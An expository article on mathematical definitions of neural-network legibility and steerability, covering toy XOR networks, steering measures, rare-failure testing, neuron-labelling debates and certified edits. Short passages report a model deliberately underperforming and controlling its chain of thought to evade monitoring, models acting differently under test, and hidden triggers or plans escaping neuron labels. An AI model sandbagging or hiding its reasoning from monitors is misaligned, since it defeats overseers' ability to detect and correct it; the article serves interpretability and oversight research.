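# Legibility and steerability of AI systems as mathematical goals

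## What do "legible" and "steerable" mean for a trained network?

A neural network is legible when a specified reader with specified resources can describe its internals well enough to draw correct conclusions about its behaviour. It is steerable when a specified kind of input or edit can move its behaviour to a chosen target with bounded side effects. Both words come from ordinary speech, and researchers have given each several incompatible mathematical definitions.

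### Inside a network

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers and computes output numbers in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. A neuron is a unit that computes one of these sums. The multipliers and added constants in the sums are the network's weights, also called parameters. They determine what function the network computes and stay fixed once training ends. The intermediate results are the network's activations, which change with every input.

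Engineers set a network's weights by training rather than by hand. The weights start out random. Training runs the network on examples and scores its errors with a single number, the loss. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and gradient descent uses these slopes to change every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats these steps many times. Engineers therefore know exactly how they trained a network, but not how it does its task. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes networks as grown rather than built.

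A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Given the text so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary software then picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its results to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which later layers use as input.

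### Every number visible, the computation unclear

Take a complete network with two inputs, two neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2.5x_1 + 2.5x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.4x_1 + 0.4x_2 - 0.4), \qquad y = 0.4h_1 - 5h_2$$

Every part of the network is visible, but most people could not tell at a glance what it does. Running it gives 0 for the input (0,0), 1 for (1,0) and (0,1), and 0 for (1,1), so it computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 exactly when the inputs differ. XOR is the standard textbook example of a task that no linear model can do, as Ma (2025) recounts in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*. (A formula $ax_1 + bx_2 + c$ would need $c=0$, $a=1$ and $b=1$ to get the first three answers right, and would then give 2 on the last.) Once we know that the network computes XOR, the weights start to make sense. The term $0.4h_1$ counts the ones, $h_2$ is above zero only when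 both inputs are 1, and the output subtracts 2 from the count in that case.

A second network, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, gives the same four answers by computing the absolute difference of the inputs. Tests on those four inputs cannot distinguish the two networks, but on (0.5, 0.5) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

We can also tell the two networks apart with an intervention, which is a deliberate change to an activation during a run, made to see what depends on it. If we set the second neuron to zero in both networks, the first network gives 2 on the input (1,1). The second still gives 0 on that input, but its output on (0,1) is now wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw the corresponding distinction between explanations. An explanation that reproduces a network's outputs may still describe a different mechanism, and their stricter standard also requires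 the explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations.

The evidence so far suggests that even a patient person can't always work out how a network does its task from its weights. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of understanding networks, published *AlgZoo*, a set of test cases. Its models perform simple algorithmic tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, all open to inspection. The largest model that ARC says it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

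### Features, circuits and superposition

Researchers who study the insides of networks need larger units than single weights. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, often as a direction. The further the activations lie along that direction, the more of the property is present. "Both inputs are on" is a feature of the first XOR network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds the causal condition that changing a feature's activation should change the behaviour associated with it, so a direction that merely correlates with a property does not qualify. A circuit is a part of the network that its discoverers claim carries out a particular task.

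In the XOR network, the feature had its own neuron. This is rare in large networks, where single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so features must share dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) points out that a space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. If three features lie in a plane, as far apart as possible at 120 degrees, a push of one unit along any of them lowers the reading on each of the other two by half a unit. Hundreds of dimensions allow much smaller overlaps, but with more features than dimensions the overlaps cannot all be zero. They affect steering as much as reading, since an edit aimed at one feature will also change the readings on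 others.

### Legible to whom?

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives an early definition of a readable model. It calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, though the limits of human patience narrow it to within a few orders of magnitude. The definition contradicts the common belief that linear models and decision trees are inherently readable, because a large enough one is harder to step through than a compact neural network. It also rules out language models. A model with 8 billion weights needs roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so a person doing one multiplication a second would take about 250 years to process a single token.

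Simulatability is still in use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to decision trees by capping their depth. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no specific protocol exists for measuring it, so it uses the share of people who correctly answer multiple-choice questions about a formula's output.

The bigger problem is that a person can step through a calculation without understanding it. At one multiplication a second, a single pass through the 1,408 parameters of ARC's largest model takes under half an hour. That model is simulatable on any generous reading, yet ARC still presents it as an unsolved case. Lipton's second notion, decomposability, requires each input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive meaning. This is closer to what people want, but he warns that such meanings can be fragile. In a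 linear model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination can change sign depending on whether the model also includes old age or infancy.

Robotics research defines legibility in terms of an observer, calling a motion legible if someone watching can infer its goal early. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes this from predictability. A motion is predictable if it is what an observer who already knew the goal would expect. The two properties can conflict. When a robot arm reaches for the right-hand of two neighbouring cups, the most predictable motion is straight to the cup, but the most legible one swings out to the right first.

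Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, score a trajectory $\xi$ that starts at $S$ and heads for the true goal $G_R$ as

$$\mathrm{Legibility}[\xi] = \frac{\int P(G_R \mid \xi_{S\to\xi(t)})\, f(t)\,dt}{\int f(t)\,dt}$$

where $P$ is the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal after seeing the motion up to time $t$, and $f(t)$ gives early moments more weight, for instance $f(t) = T - t$ for a motion of length $T$. With invented numbers: over four time steps weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1, a direct reach might produce probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, for a score of 0.64. An exaggerated reach that produces 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1 scores 0.85. The probabilities themselves come from a model of the observer, who expects efficient motion and judges each goal by how efficient the path so far would be as a way of getting there.

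That model of the observer is inaccurate when the motion is highly exaggerated. An optimiser can keep raising the legibility score by making the motion stranger, so Dragan and Srinivasa capped how far it could stray from the efficient path and tested several caps on 320 people recruited online. As the cap was loosened, legibility rose at first and then levelled off. In a follow-up with 90 people, viewers of the most exaggerated motion were less confident about the goal than viewers of the moderate one. The formula assumes an observer who keeps comparing the two goals, but real people start to suspect that the robot is pursuing neither. The model also needs to include where the observer stands. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa criticise earlier methods for assuming an observer who sees everything.

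This suggests that "legible" is incomplete unless we specify the reader and the purpose. Someone who writes in a programming language every day but doesn't know how a microchip works can read a program well enough to fix a bug, but not to predict the machine's power consumption. A farmer and a vet read the same sheep differently. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) make interpretability depend on the user's ability to compute, approximate or describe a model, and compare it to description length, the size of the shortest program that does the same job. The comparison helps up to a point, but the shortest program may be hard to follow, and, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, compressing a file does not obviously help anyone understand it.

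### What steering adds

Accuracy is about whether a model gives right answers to fixed questions. Steerability is about whether its behaviour follows when the target moves. A weather model can be superb at forecasting and offer no way at all to make its reports shorter or more cautious. (Corrigibility, a neighbouring term in AI safety, concerns whether a system resists correction, which is a separate matter from whether a given lever moves its behaviour.)

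People can steer a trained network in three main ways. A user can change the prompt. An engineer can edit the activations while the model runs, which affects only that run. A developer can train the model further, which changes the weights and so persists. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), a software toolkit from IBM Research, sorts steering methods along these lines and adds a fourth, changing how software picks tokens from the model's probabilities.

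The meaning of "steerable" depends on how the model is steered. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, study steering by prompts. They place texts in a space whose axes are attributes such as length and reading difficulty, and measure the distance between the rewrite the user asked for and the one the model produced. They call error along the requested direction miscalibration and error at right angles to it a side effect, as when a request for prose that is harder to read also makes the text longer. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) studies steering by adding a fixed vector to the activations. It measures how strongly the model favours the wanted answer over the unwanted one at various strengths of the vector, and defines steerability as the slope of the line that best fits these measurements.

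Better steerability means a smaller number on Chang and colleagues' measure but a larger slope. The slope also doesn't account for side effects, and because it describes a straight line, it can miss a point where the effect reverses. When Miehling and colleagues strengthened an edit to a small language model's attention (the part that moves information between positions in a text), the model followed instructions best at a moderate strength and less well beyond it.

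Nor does reading a network automatically hand anyone a lever. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers can locate a mechanism, confirm it by intervention, and still fail to control the behaviour reliably. (Control theory, the mathematics of guiding machines, has long treated the two abilities separately, as observability and controllability.)

### Four tests for a formal notion

Any definition can be made precise. A useful one should also pass four tests, and each is easy to fail.

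1. It names its reader and the cost of reading. "A network is legible if people can understand it" fails, because it leaves open which people and how long they may take. For steerability the counterpart is who steers, by what means and in how many attempts.
2. Some networks fail it. "A network is legible if an exact description of it exists" excludes nothing, since a list of weights is an exact description of any network. Steerability has a related trap. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, ask how close a user can get to the best output that the model is capable of producing, and they point out that a model with only one possible output is then perfectly steerable. Their notion does exclude some models, but it needs a second measure, of the range of outputs, to keep out the useless ones.
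3. Someone can check it. Description length in its exact form fails, because no algorithm can find the length of the shortest program in every case. At best one finds a short program and learns that the true minimum is no longer than that.
4. Passing it says something about behaviour not yet seen. A table of the four XOR answers is short, cheap to read and correct for both of the small networks above. It is no help with (0.5, 0.5), where they disagree.

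Simulatability does fairly well on the first three once the time limit is fixed. On unseen behaviour, a person can work out the outputs only one input at a time, and learns nothing about all the inputs together. Dragan's score does well in its original setting, where the unseen behaviour is the rest of the motion. But the observer there chooses from a short list of goals, the objects on the table, and nobody has such a list for a language model. A definition for networks that relies on a reader's inferences has to specify the options the reader is choosing between.

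## What would a mathematical definition add to the tools that already exist?

Developers already judge networks by running tests, reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, and looking for meaning in individual neurons. A mathematical definition of legibility is worth having only if it supports conclusions that these methods cannot. The clearest gap in the existing methods concerns rare failures.

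### Clean tests and rare failures

Suppose a network fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and an overseer runs $n$ independent tests drawn from the same source as real use. The chance that all of them come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A network with a higher failure rate than this would pass all $n$ tests less than 5% of the time, so $n$ clean tests bound the rate at about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. After 10,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000.

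A fault that occurs once in a million uses has about a 1% chance of showing up in those 10,000 tests, but would occur about 1,000 times in a billion uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 3 million clean tests, and lowering it to one in a billion takes 3 billion.

The calculation also assumes that tests resemble real use. That assumption breaks down if people go looking for inputs that make the model fail, or if the model behaves differently when it is under test. OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 advise developers to track whether models recognise tests, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. (ARC's alternative is to estimate failure rates from the weights, without waiting for a sample to fail.)

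Overseers can also use a model's written reasoning as evidence. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which developers monitor for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought, and it could deliberately underperform without detection when testers told it to evade monitoring. These results come mostly from tests with such instructions, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than the older model. Even so, OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond its written reasoning.

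Developers have also started to demand explicit arguments for safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case, a practice taken from safety-critical industries, as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In a September 2026 post quoted by The Indian Express, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company had introduced them by November. OpenAI has since proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposed criteria for the first threshold centre on how well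 people can monitor the model.

A claim about legibility can help such an argument only if it implies something about failures. "We can read 90% of this network" sounds as if it does.

### The claim that networks are already readable

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-wrote a 2020 paper that made one neuron in InceptionV1, a Google image-recognition model, a standard example of a single unit responding to unrelated concepts, in this case cat faces and the fronts of cars. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, he argues that the neuron responds to a V shape, which would explain why pool-table corners and bullet-train noses also activate it and why round shapes suppress it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify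 that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

Cammarata proposes that most shared neurons start with one concept and grow related offshoots during training, a process he calls recursive generalisation. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". This explanation competes with superposition, which relies on the unrelated features in a neuron rarely occurring at the same time.

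To find out how common such neurons are, Cammarata audited language models using current AI tools. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, has 307,200 neurons. The Hindustan Times reports that he judged about 70% of a random sample of 500 to have just one main meaning, whereas in 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he had interpreted 1.7% of the model's neurons. For Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger open model, he counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately, as two "poles". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* gives his preliminary estimates: nearly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

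The two GPT-2 XL figures measure different things. The older one appears to come from a project in which GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron. According to *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, these explanations captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 neurons (1.7% of the total). An explanation captures half the variance if using it to predict the neuron's activations gives half the squared error of always guessing the average.

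A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test. Suppose one fires 8 units above its usual level on the 1% of tokens that concern invoices, and otherwise fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1. The label "invoices" accounts for a variance of $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 8^2 \approx 0.63$, and the fluctuations add another 0.99, so the label captures only 39% of the total. Better tools probably explain part of the rise from 1.7% to 70%, but the looser standard explains an unknown share of it. (Sampling error matters much less. With 500 neurons it is about 4 percentage points either way.)

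Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that several of the essay's examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning, and that he does not think the work significantly changes the overall picture.

Cammarata's method makes the objection hard to dismiss. When a neuron seems to mix topics, he searches for a description that covers all of them. One neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on strings of encoded text and some Bengali. He decoded the strings, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words again. This is good evidence for a single meaning, since the decoding could have turned up anything. In other cases, an inventive reader might find a common theme in almost any collection of examples. An auditor could measure this by mixing in fake neurons, each combining the activity of two unrelated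 real ones. If the auditor also found a single meaning for most of the fakes, the 90% would reflect the auditor's ingenuity more than the network's structure.

### What a percentage would have to imply

Even if every neuron in a network is labelled correctly, the labels can leave out what the network does with each neuron's output. In the two-neuron XOR network, the first neuron is correctly labelled as counting how many inputs are on, and the second as firing when both are on. If we change the output weight on the second neuron from −5 to +5, the network gives 4 instead of 0 on the input (1,1). Both labels remain true, because they describe only what makes each neuron fire.

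Nanda has a related worry about combinations of neurons. In an example that the Hindustan Times attributes to him, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Both labels could be accurate without revealing the plan. Labelling each neuron in GPT-2 XL separately takes 307,200 labels, but the model has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and the plan might depend on three or more neurons.

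Labels have the same weakness as behavioural tests, because auditors assign them by looking at examples. If an auditor checks 1,000 independent activations of a neuron and the label fits every one, by the $3/n$ rule as many as 3 in 1,000 of its other activations may mean something else. A neuron that responds to invoices, and once in a million activations to a secret password, would pass as having one main meaning.

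Cammarata has a partial answer to the problem of completeness. He compares understanding a network to solving a jigsaw or a crossword, where each piece constrains the ones around it, and suggests that mapping a whole network may be easier than mapping only the parts that matter for safety. If he is right, errors in the labels should become easier to spot as the map fills in, though his argument doesn't quantify the harm the remaining errors could do. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) notes that he presents the essay as a working hypothesis and separates his observations from his more speculative hopes. The technical companion paper had not yet appeared when the essay was published.

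To rely on the percentage of a system that has been explained, an overseer needs a rule that converts it into a bound on failures. Suppose 1,000 neurons feed into a single number, and the system takes a dangerous action if that number exceeds a threshold. A description accounts exactly for 900 of the neurons, including what they add to the number, and shows that on the relevant inputs these 900 always leave it at least 2 units below the threshold. If each of the other 100 can add at most 0.01, together they add at most 1, and the action cannot occur. If each can add 0.05, together they might add 5, and the description does not rule out the action. The share of explained neurons is 90% in both cases, so the overseer needs to know how much influence the unexplained ones have. That influence is much harder to bound in a real network because their effects pass through many later layers.

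The same gap affects steering. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a hopeful response to the essay, imagines engineers deactivating the parts of a model responsible for cheating or deceiving, though it concedes that Cammarata may be right about his breakthrough but wrong about what it means. To deactivate those parts safely, engineers would need to know everything else they do. Anthropic acknowledged a similar limit in 2024, after identifying millions of features in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Exame, the company accepted that mapping what a model represents does not explain all of its calculations or show by itself that the model is safer.

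### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for anything as strong as a bound on failures. The dispute grew out of disappointment with an earlier programme, begun in 2023, in which interpretability teams tried to map concepts to combinations of neurons instead of single ones. This had early success on small models. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes what went wrong over the next two years. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results. A feature labelled "God" might fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion. For practical jobs such as detecting lies, the maps generally worked no better than simpler methods.

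In 2025 Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argued for pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers should work on real models, choose problems where they can measure success, and accept partial understanding if it helps. Leo Gao defends a more ambitious long-term bet on finding circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. A circuit is sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when the rest of the network is disabled, and necessary if disabling it removes the behaviour. Gao expects this deeper understanding to carry over when models change, whereas a technique that merely works on current models might fail on the next ones.

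Researchers who take the pragmatic position have the better record of correcting their mistakes, because comparing a useless method with a simple baseline exposes its failure. They rely on feedback, however, and rare failures provide almost none. A team can measure how well a lie detector works on a thousand known lies, but good performance on common lies does not show whether it would catch a rare one, and the team cannot make such a measurement for a fault that nobody has triggered.

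The ambitious programme could in principle cover faults that nobody has seen, but its goal is underspecified. A circuit may be necessary and sufficient on a researcher's test prompts but neither on other prompts. In the XOR network, for example, the first neuron alone is sufficient to give the right answer on (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), and the second neuron matters only on (1,1). A mathematical definition could make a modest contribution by specifying the range of inputs and the permitted error. Without these, two researchers can look at the same circuit and disagree about whether the work is finished.

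### Is mathematics too slow?

Interpretability has no universal definition, because people want explanations for different purposes. This is an objection only to seeking a single definition, since definitions of legibility could vary with the reader and the task. Cryptographers have no universal definition of a secure code either. They use a family of definitions, each specifying what the attacker can see and how much computation the attacker can do, and they prove theorems about each one.

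A more serious worry is that mathematics may move too slowly. Mathematicians have to find correct statements and then prove them, while engineers change network designs from year to year. Theory may therefore end up adding rigour to discoveries others have already made, or explaining narrow models of effects they have already observed.

The case for trying anyway is that mathematics has proved useful elsewhere. Algebraic topology started from informal ideas about shape, such as that a space can contain a sphere but not the solid ball inside it. Turning these ideas into exact definitions took long, tedious work, but it gave mathematicians tools they can apply to shapes they have never seen before. Similarly, pure mathematicians developed much of the theory of Lie groups, which describes continuous symmetries, for their own reasons, and physicists later used it to make predictions. If interpretability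 has to work reliably on large models that nobody has examined yet, it may need tools of this kind.

Both precedents have weaknesses. Mathematicians tend to move towards questions that suit their methods, which may not be the ones an overseer needs answered. Physics studies nature, which has turned out to be unusually easy to describe mathematically, and a network trained by gradient descent on human text may not be. Still, a definition takes less work than a full theory. A definition that refers only to a network's inputs, outputs and activations can also still apply after a design change that makes theorems about a specific architecture obsolete.

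### Debugging with certified edits

Another proposal is to give interpretability a narrower goal, debuggability. An engineer should be able to trace a fault to a mechanism, change that mechanism, and prove that the change works on a bounded set of inputs. Proponents do not expect to prove that a language model will never produce harmful output. They compare the task to maintaining a web browser, where engineers can prove that a particular routine handles memory safely even though nobody can prove that the whole program will never crash.

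Let $D$ be the chosen set of inputs, $f$ the network and $f'$ the network after an edit. Write $B(x)$ for "the unwanted behaviour occurs on input $x$" and $M(x)$ for "the suspected mechanism is active on $x$". In a strict form, the proposal asks for two facts:

$$\text{for every } x \in D:\quad B(x) \text{ holds exactly when } M(x) \text{ does}$$

$$\text{for every } x \in D:\quad f' \text{ does not show the behaviour, and } f'(x) = f(x) \text{ unless } B(x)$$

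The first condition locates the fault, and any input that violates it is a counterexample the engineer can inspect. The second requires the edit to remove the fault and leave everything else in $D$ unchanged. Both conditions apply to every input in $D$, however rare.

The XOR network is small enough to show the whole procedure. Suppose its owner wanted it to compute "or", so its answer of 0 on (1,1) should be 1. Let $D$ be the four inputs made of zeros and ones. The second neuron is active only on (1,1), so it satisfies the first condition. Changing its output weight from −5 to −2.5 raises the answer on (1,1) from 0 to 1 and leaves the other three answers unchanged, which we can certify by checking all four inputs.

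Now let $D$ be every pair of numbers between 0 and 1. There are infinitely many pairs, so we can't check them one by one, but two cases cover them all, depending on the sum $s = x_1 + x_2$. When $s \le 1$, the second neuron is off and the output is $s$, both before and after the edit. When $s > 1$, the output was $2 - s$ and is now 1. If the bug is only the wrong answer at (1,1), the edit has an unintended side effect, such as changing the output at (0.6, 0.6) from 0.8 to 1. The certificate for the four original inputs was valid, but it did not rule out changes at other inputs.

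Larger networks need more steps. Engineers would split a mechanism into regions where it follows a fixed formula, as above, and look for directions in the activations whose meaning stays stable, so that edits can be narrow. They would then assemble the pieces into a circuit and prove that it matches a symbolic specification on $D$. Automated solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou can already reason exhaustively about small networks of suitable design. Scaling up is difficult because each additional ReLU neuron can double the number of cases and the general problem is provably hard. Standard attention is also an obstacle to these solvers, so the proposal might require developers to redesign part of the transformer.

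Debuggability does well on most of the four tests for a formal notion. Networks can fail it, a solver can check it when $D$ is simple enough, and it covers unseen inputs inside $D$. But its immediate use is in a solver, and the proposal does not specify how a human operator would use the results. For language models, the main difficulty is choosing $D$. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, so a proof has to handle them in large groups. The engineer also has to define the unwanted behaviour precisely enough for a solver to check for it. If a prompt longer than $D$ allows triggers a one-in-a-million fault, the proof does not cover that fault.

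## Can legibility be defined relative to a reader?

The debugging proposal certifies edits but does not specify what a person would learn from the certificate. Several recent definitions instead start with a mathematical description of the reader.

### Two routes to the same answer

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, propose a definition they call inference equivariance. A network $m$ turns an input into an output. A translation turns the network's inputs and outputs into terms the reader understands, and the reader's own reasoning $h$ turns a translated input into an answer. The network is interpretable for that reader, under that translation, if

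$$\tau_Y(m(x)) = h(\tau_X(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

where $\tau_X$ translates inputs and $\tau_Y$ translates outputs.

We can picture this as a square. The network's computation runs along the top edge, from its input at the top left to its output at the top right. The translations run down the two sides, and the reader's reasoning runs along the bottom. The square "commutes" if both routes from the top left to the bottom right always give the same answer.

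In one of the paper's examples, a network classifies pictures of the digits 0 and 1. The input $x_1$ is 1 if the digit is a one, $x_2$ is 1 if it is red, and an output of 1 means "even". On the input (0,0), the top route gives "even" because the network outputs 1. The bottom route translates (0,0) to "not a one, not red", and a reader who knows that the digit must then be a zero also answers "even". The routes also agree on (0,1), a red zero, and on (1,0), a one in some other colour. But if the network outputs 1 on (1,1), a red one, the reader's answer of "odd" is a wrong prediction, and the network is only partially interpretable for that reader.

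The definition allows any reader. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that every function is interpretable in principle, since some reader and some translation will make the square commute. For a network that classifies images of 100 black-or-white pixels, the reader could use a lookup table listing the output for every possible image. The table satisfies the definition, but it has $2^{100}$ (about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$) rows, so checking it at a billion rows a second would take about 40 trillion years.

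The translation can also do the reader's work. Suppose a reader cannot reason about XOR. If $\tau_X$ turns (0,1) and (1,0) into the word "yes" and the other two inputs into "no", the reader only has to repeat the word for the square to commute, because $\tau_X$ has already computed XOR. Causal abstraction, which compares a network with a simpler description by intervening on both, has a similar problem. The definition also covers only inputs and outputs, so both small XOR networks satisfy it on the four binary inputs, although they work differently.

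### A smaller table

To make checking affordable, Barbiero and colleagues insert a small set of concepts between the input and the answer. If five yes-or-no concepts carry everything about the 100 pixels that matters to the output, the reader's table needs only $2^5 = 32$ rows, and each row covers every image with the same concepts. Formally, they require

$$I(Y; X \mid C) = 0$$

which means that for someone who already knows the concepts $C$, the input $X$ carries no further information about the output $Y$.

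They define a concept as a set of descriptions paired with the objects that fit them. The concept "red" is the word "red" together with all red things. A translation is sound if it keeps the objects the same, so it may turn "red" into the Latin "rubrum" but not into "unum", which means "one".

Their main theorem states that a reader can check the square in fewer steps than the full table requires if and only if a small enough set of concepts exists and the translation is sound. The theorem's proof works by counting table rows, so the "only if" half applies only to readers who check row by row. Other readers could use a proof that covers many inputs at once, as the two-case argument about the edited XOR network did for infinitely many.

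The count also leaves out the step from pixels to concepts. If one of the five concepts is "contains a closed loop", someone still has to establish that the network's loop variable is on for exactly the images that contain a loop, and the variable could be wrong on any of the $2^{100}$ images. The theorem assumes a sound translation, which includes assuming that the variable is right on all of them.

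A square can commute even when the variable names mislead people. Barbiero and colleagues describe a network whose variables have Latin names, but "unum" ("one") is on for zeros and "nulla" ("none") is on for ones. The square commutes if the translation pairs "unum" with "zero" and "nulla" with "one", but a person who trusts the Latin names will misread every digit. When several translations fit the data equally well, the reader needs further evidence to choose between them.

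### Four symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* that correct prediction is necessary but not sufficient for interpretability. They add three conditions to inference equivariance and call all four symmetries, because each requires something to stay the same under a transformation such as translation or compression. They hypothesize that the four together are sufficient.

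| Symmetry | What must hold | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | The reader can predict the model's outputs after translation | Models that match nothing the reader can reason with |
| Information invariance | A much smaller set of variables keeps everything in the input that matters to the output | Feature attribution, which scores the importance of each raw input, such as a pixel |
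| Concept-closure invariance | The model's concepts apply to the same objects as the reader's | Decision trees and additive models that work on raw pixels |
| Structural invariance | The model has a form the reader can reason about, such as a weighted sum | Sparse autoencoders, and models that feed readable concepts into an unconstrained network |

Structural invariance excludes much of current practice. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a long list of features, with only a few active at a time. Barbiero and colleagues reject it because nothing constrains how those features combine to produce an output. They also reject unconstrained networks, however accurate, for medical risk scores that doctors need to move in only one direction as a risk factor increases.

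They illustrate structural invariance with a probabilistic version of XOR and two readers. A student who can reason only with weighted sums cannot predict the model, but a researcher can, because the researcher also knows weighted sums with an extra term proportional to how far the sum of the two inputs exceeds 1. Adding the inputs and subtracting twice that excess gives the same answers as the first XOR network for all inputs between 0 and 1, so the researcher could recognise that network as a familiar type.

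A reader who recognises a model's type may still be unable to predict its output. A weighted sum with a million terms belongs to the student's class of models, but the student could not work out its output in a reasonable time. Lipton objected to calling linear models readable for this reason. The 2026 paper concludes that readers can predict any model that fits their class, but this holds only if the class limits size as well as form.

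### Compressing the structure, keeping the behaviour

The symmetries are most useful for designing a new model. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) points out that the symmetries are hard to apply to an existing network, which may not satisfy them. The paper instead places any interpretation of a network on a scale.

They separate a model's structure from its behaviour. The structure is a diagram of boxes connected by wires, and the behaviour is what each box computes. An interpretation describes the boxes in human terms. The description a box gets from its place in the diagram must agree with the description someone would give after studying what the box does. Otherwise someone might label a box "colour" because of its position even though it computes something else.

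The label "a mathematical function" would pass this check for every box. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require that a reader could rebuild each box from its description with limited error:

$$d(f, \hat f) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every box } f$$

where $\hat f$ is the rebuilt box and $d$ is a chosen measure of difference. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the rebuilt boxes combine into the original model. If it is not, errors can grow as they pass through the network. Suppose each of 20 layers adds an error of $\varepsilon$ and can double any error that reaches it. The error at the output could then be about a million times $\varepsilon$, so a tolerance for the parts bounds the behaviour of the whole only if someone also bounds this growth.

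Among the interpretations that meet the tolerance, they prefer the one with the lowest description length:

$$L = L_{\text{wiring}} + L_{\text{boxes}} + L_{\text{reading}}$$

The wiring and box terms depend only on the model, while $L_{\text{reading}}$ measures how much it takes to relate the boxes to the reader's concepts. Compressive refinement means redrawing the diagram to reduce $L_{\text{wiring}} + L_{\text{boxes}}$ without changing the model's behaviour.

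The paper illustrates the method with a hand calculation and reports no experiments on trained networks. The example is a linear classifier that identifies an animal and its colour from 64 input features. Each parameter counts for 8 bits, and each box or wire for 16. As a single box with 256 parameters, the classifier takes 2,096 bits. A version with three boxes, in which a shared box feeds both the animal part and the colour part, takes 1,824. Removing the connection from the shared box to the colour part, which does not need it, reduces the total to 1,744 and separates the two pathways.

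The animal pathway now consists of two linear boxes in a row, with 136 parameters in total. They can be merged into one equivalent linear box with only 64 parameters. Counted the same way as before, the merged diagram takes 1,136 bits in total. It is better if only the overall behaviour has to match, but it omits an intermediate step that the original network performs. Gauderis and colleagues recognise the general trade-off. Looser matching can find patterns that span several parts of the network, which matching every part would miss, but it ties the description less closely to the network.

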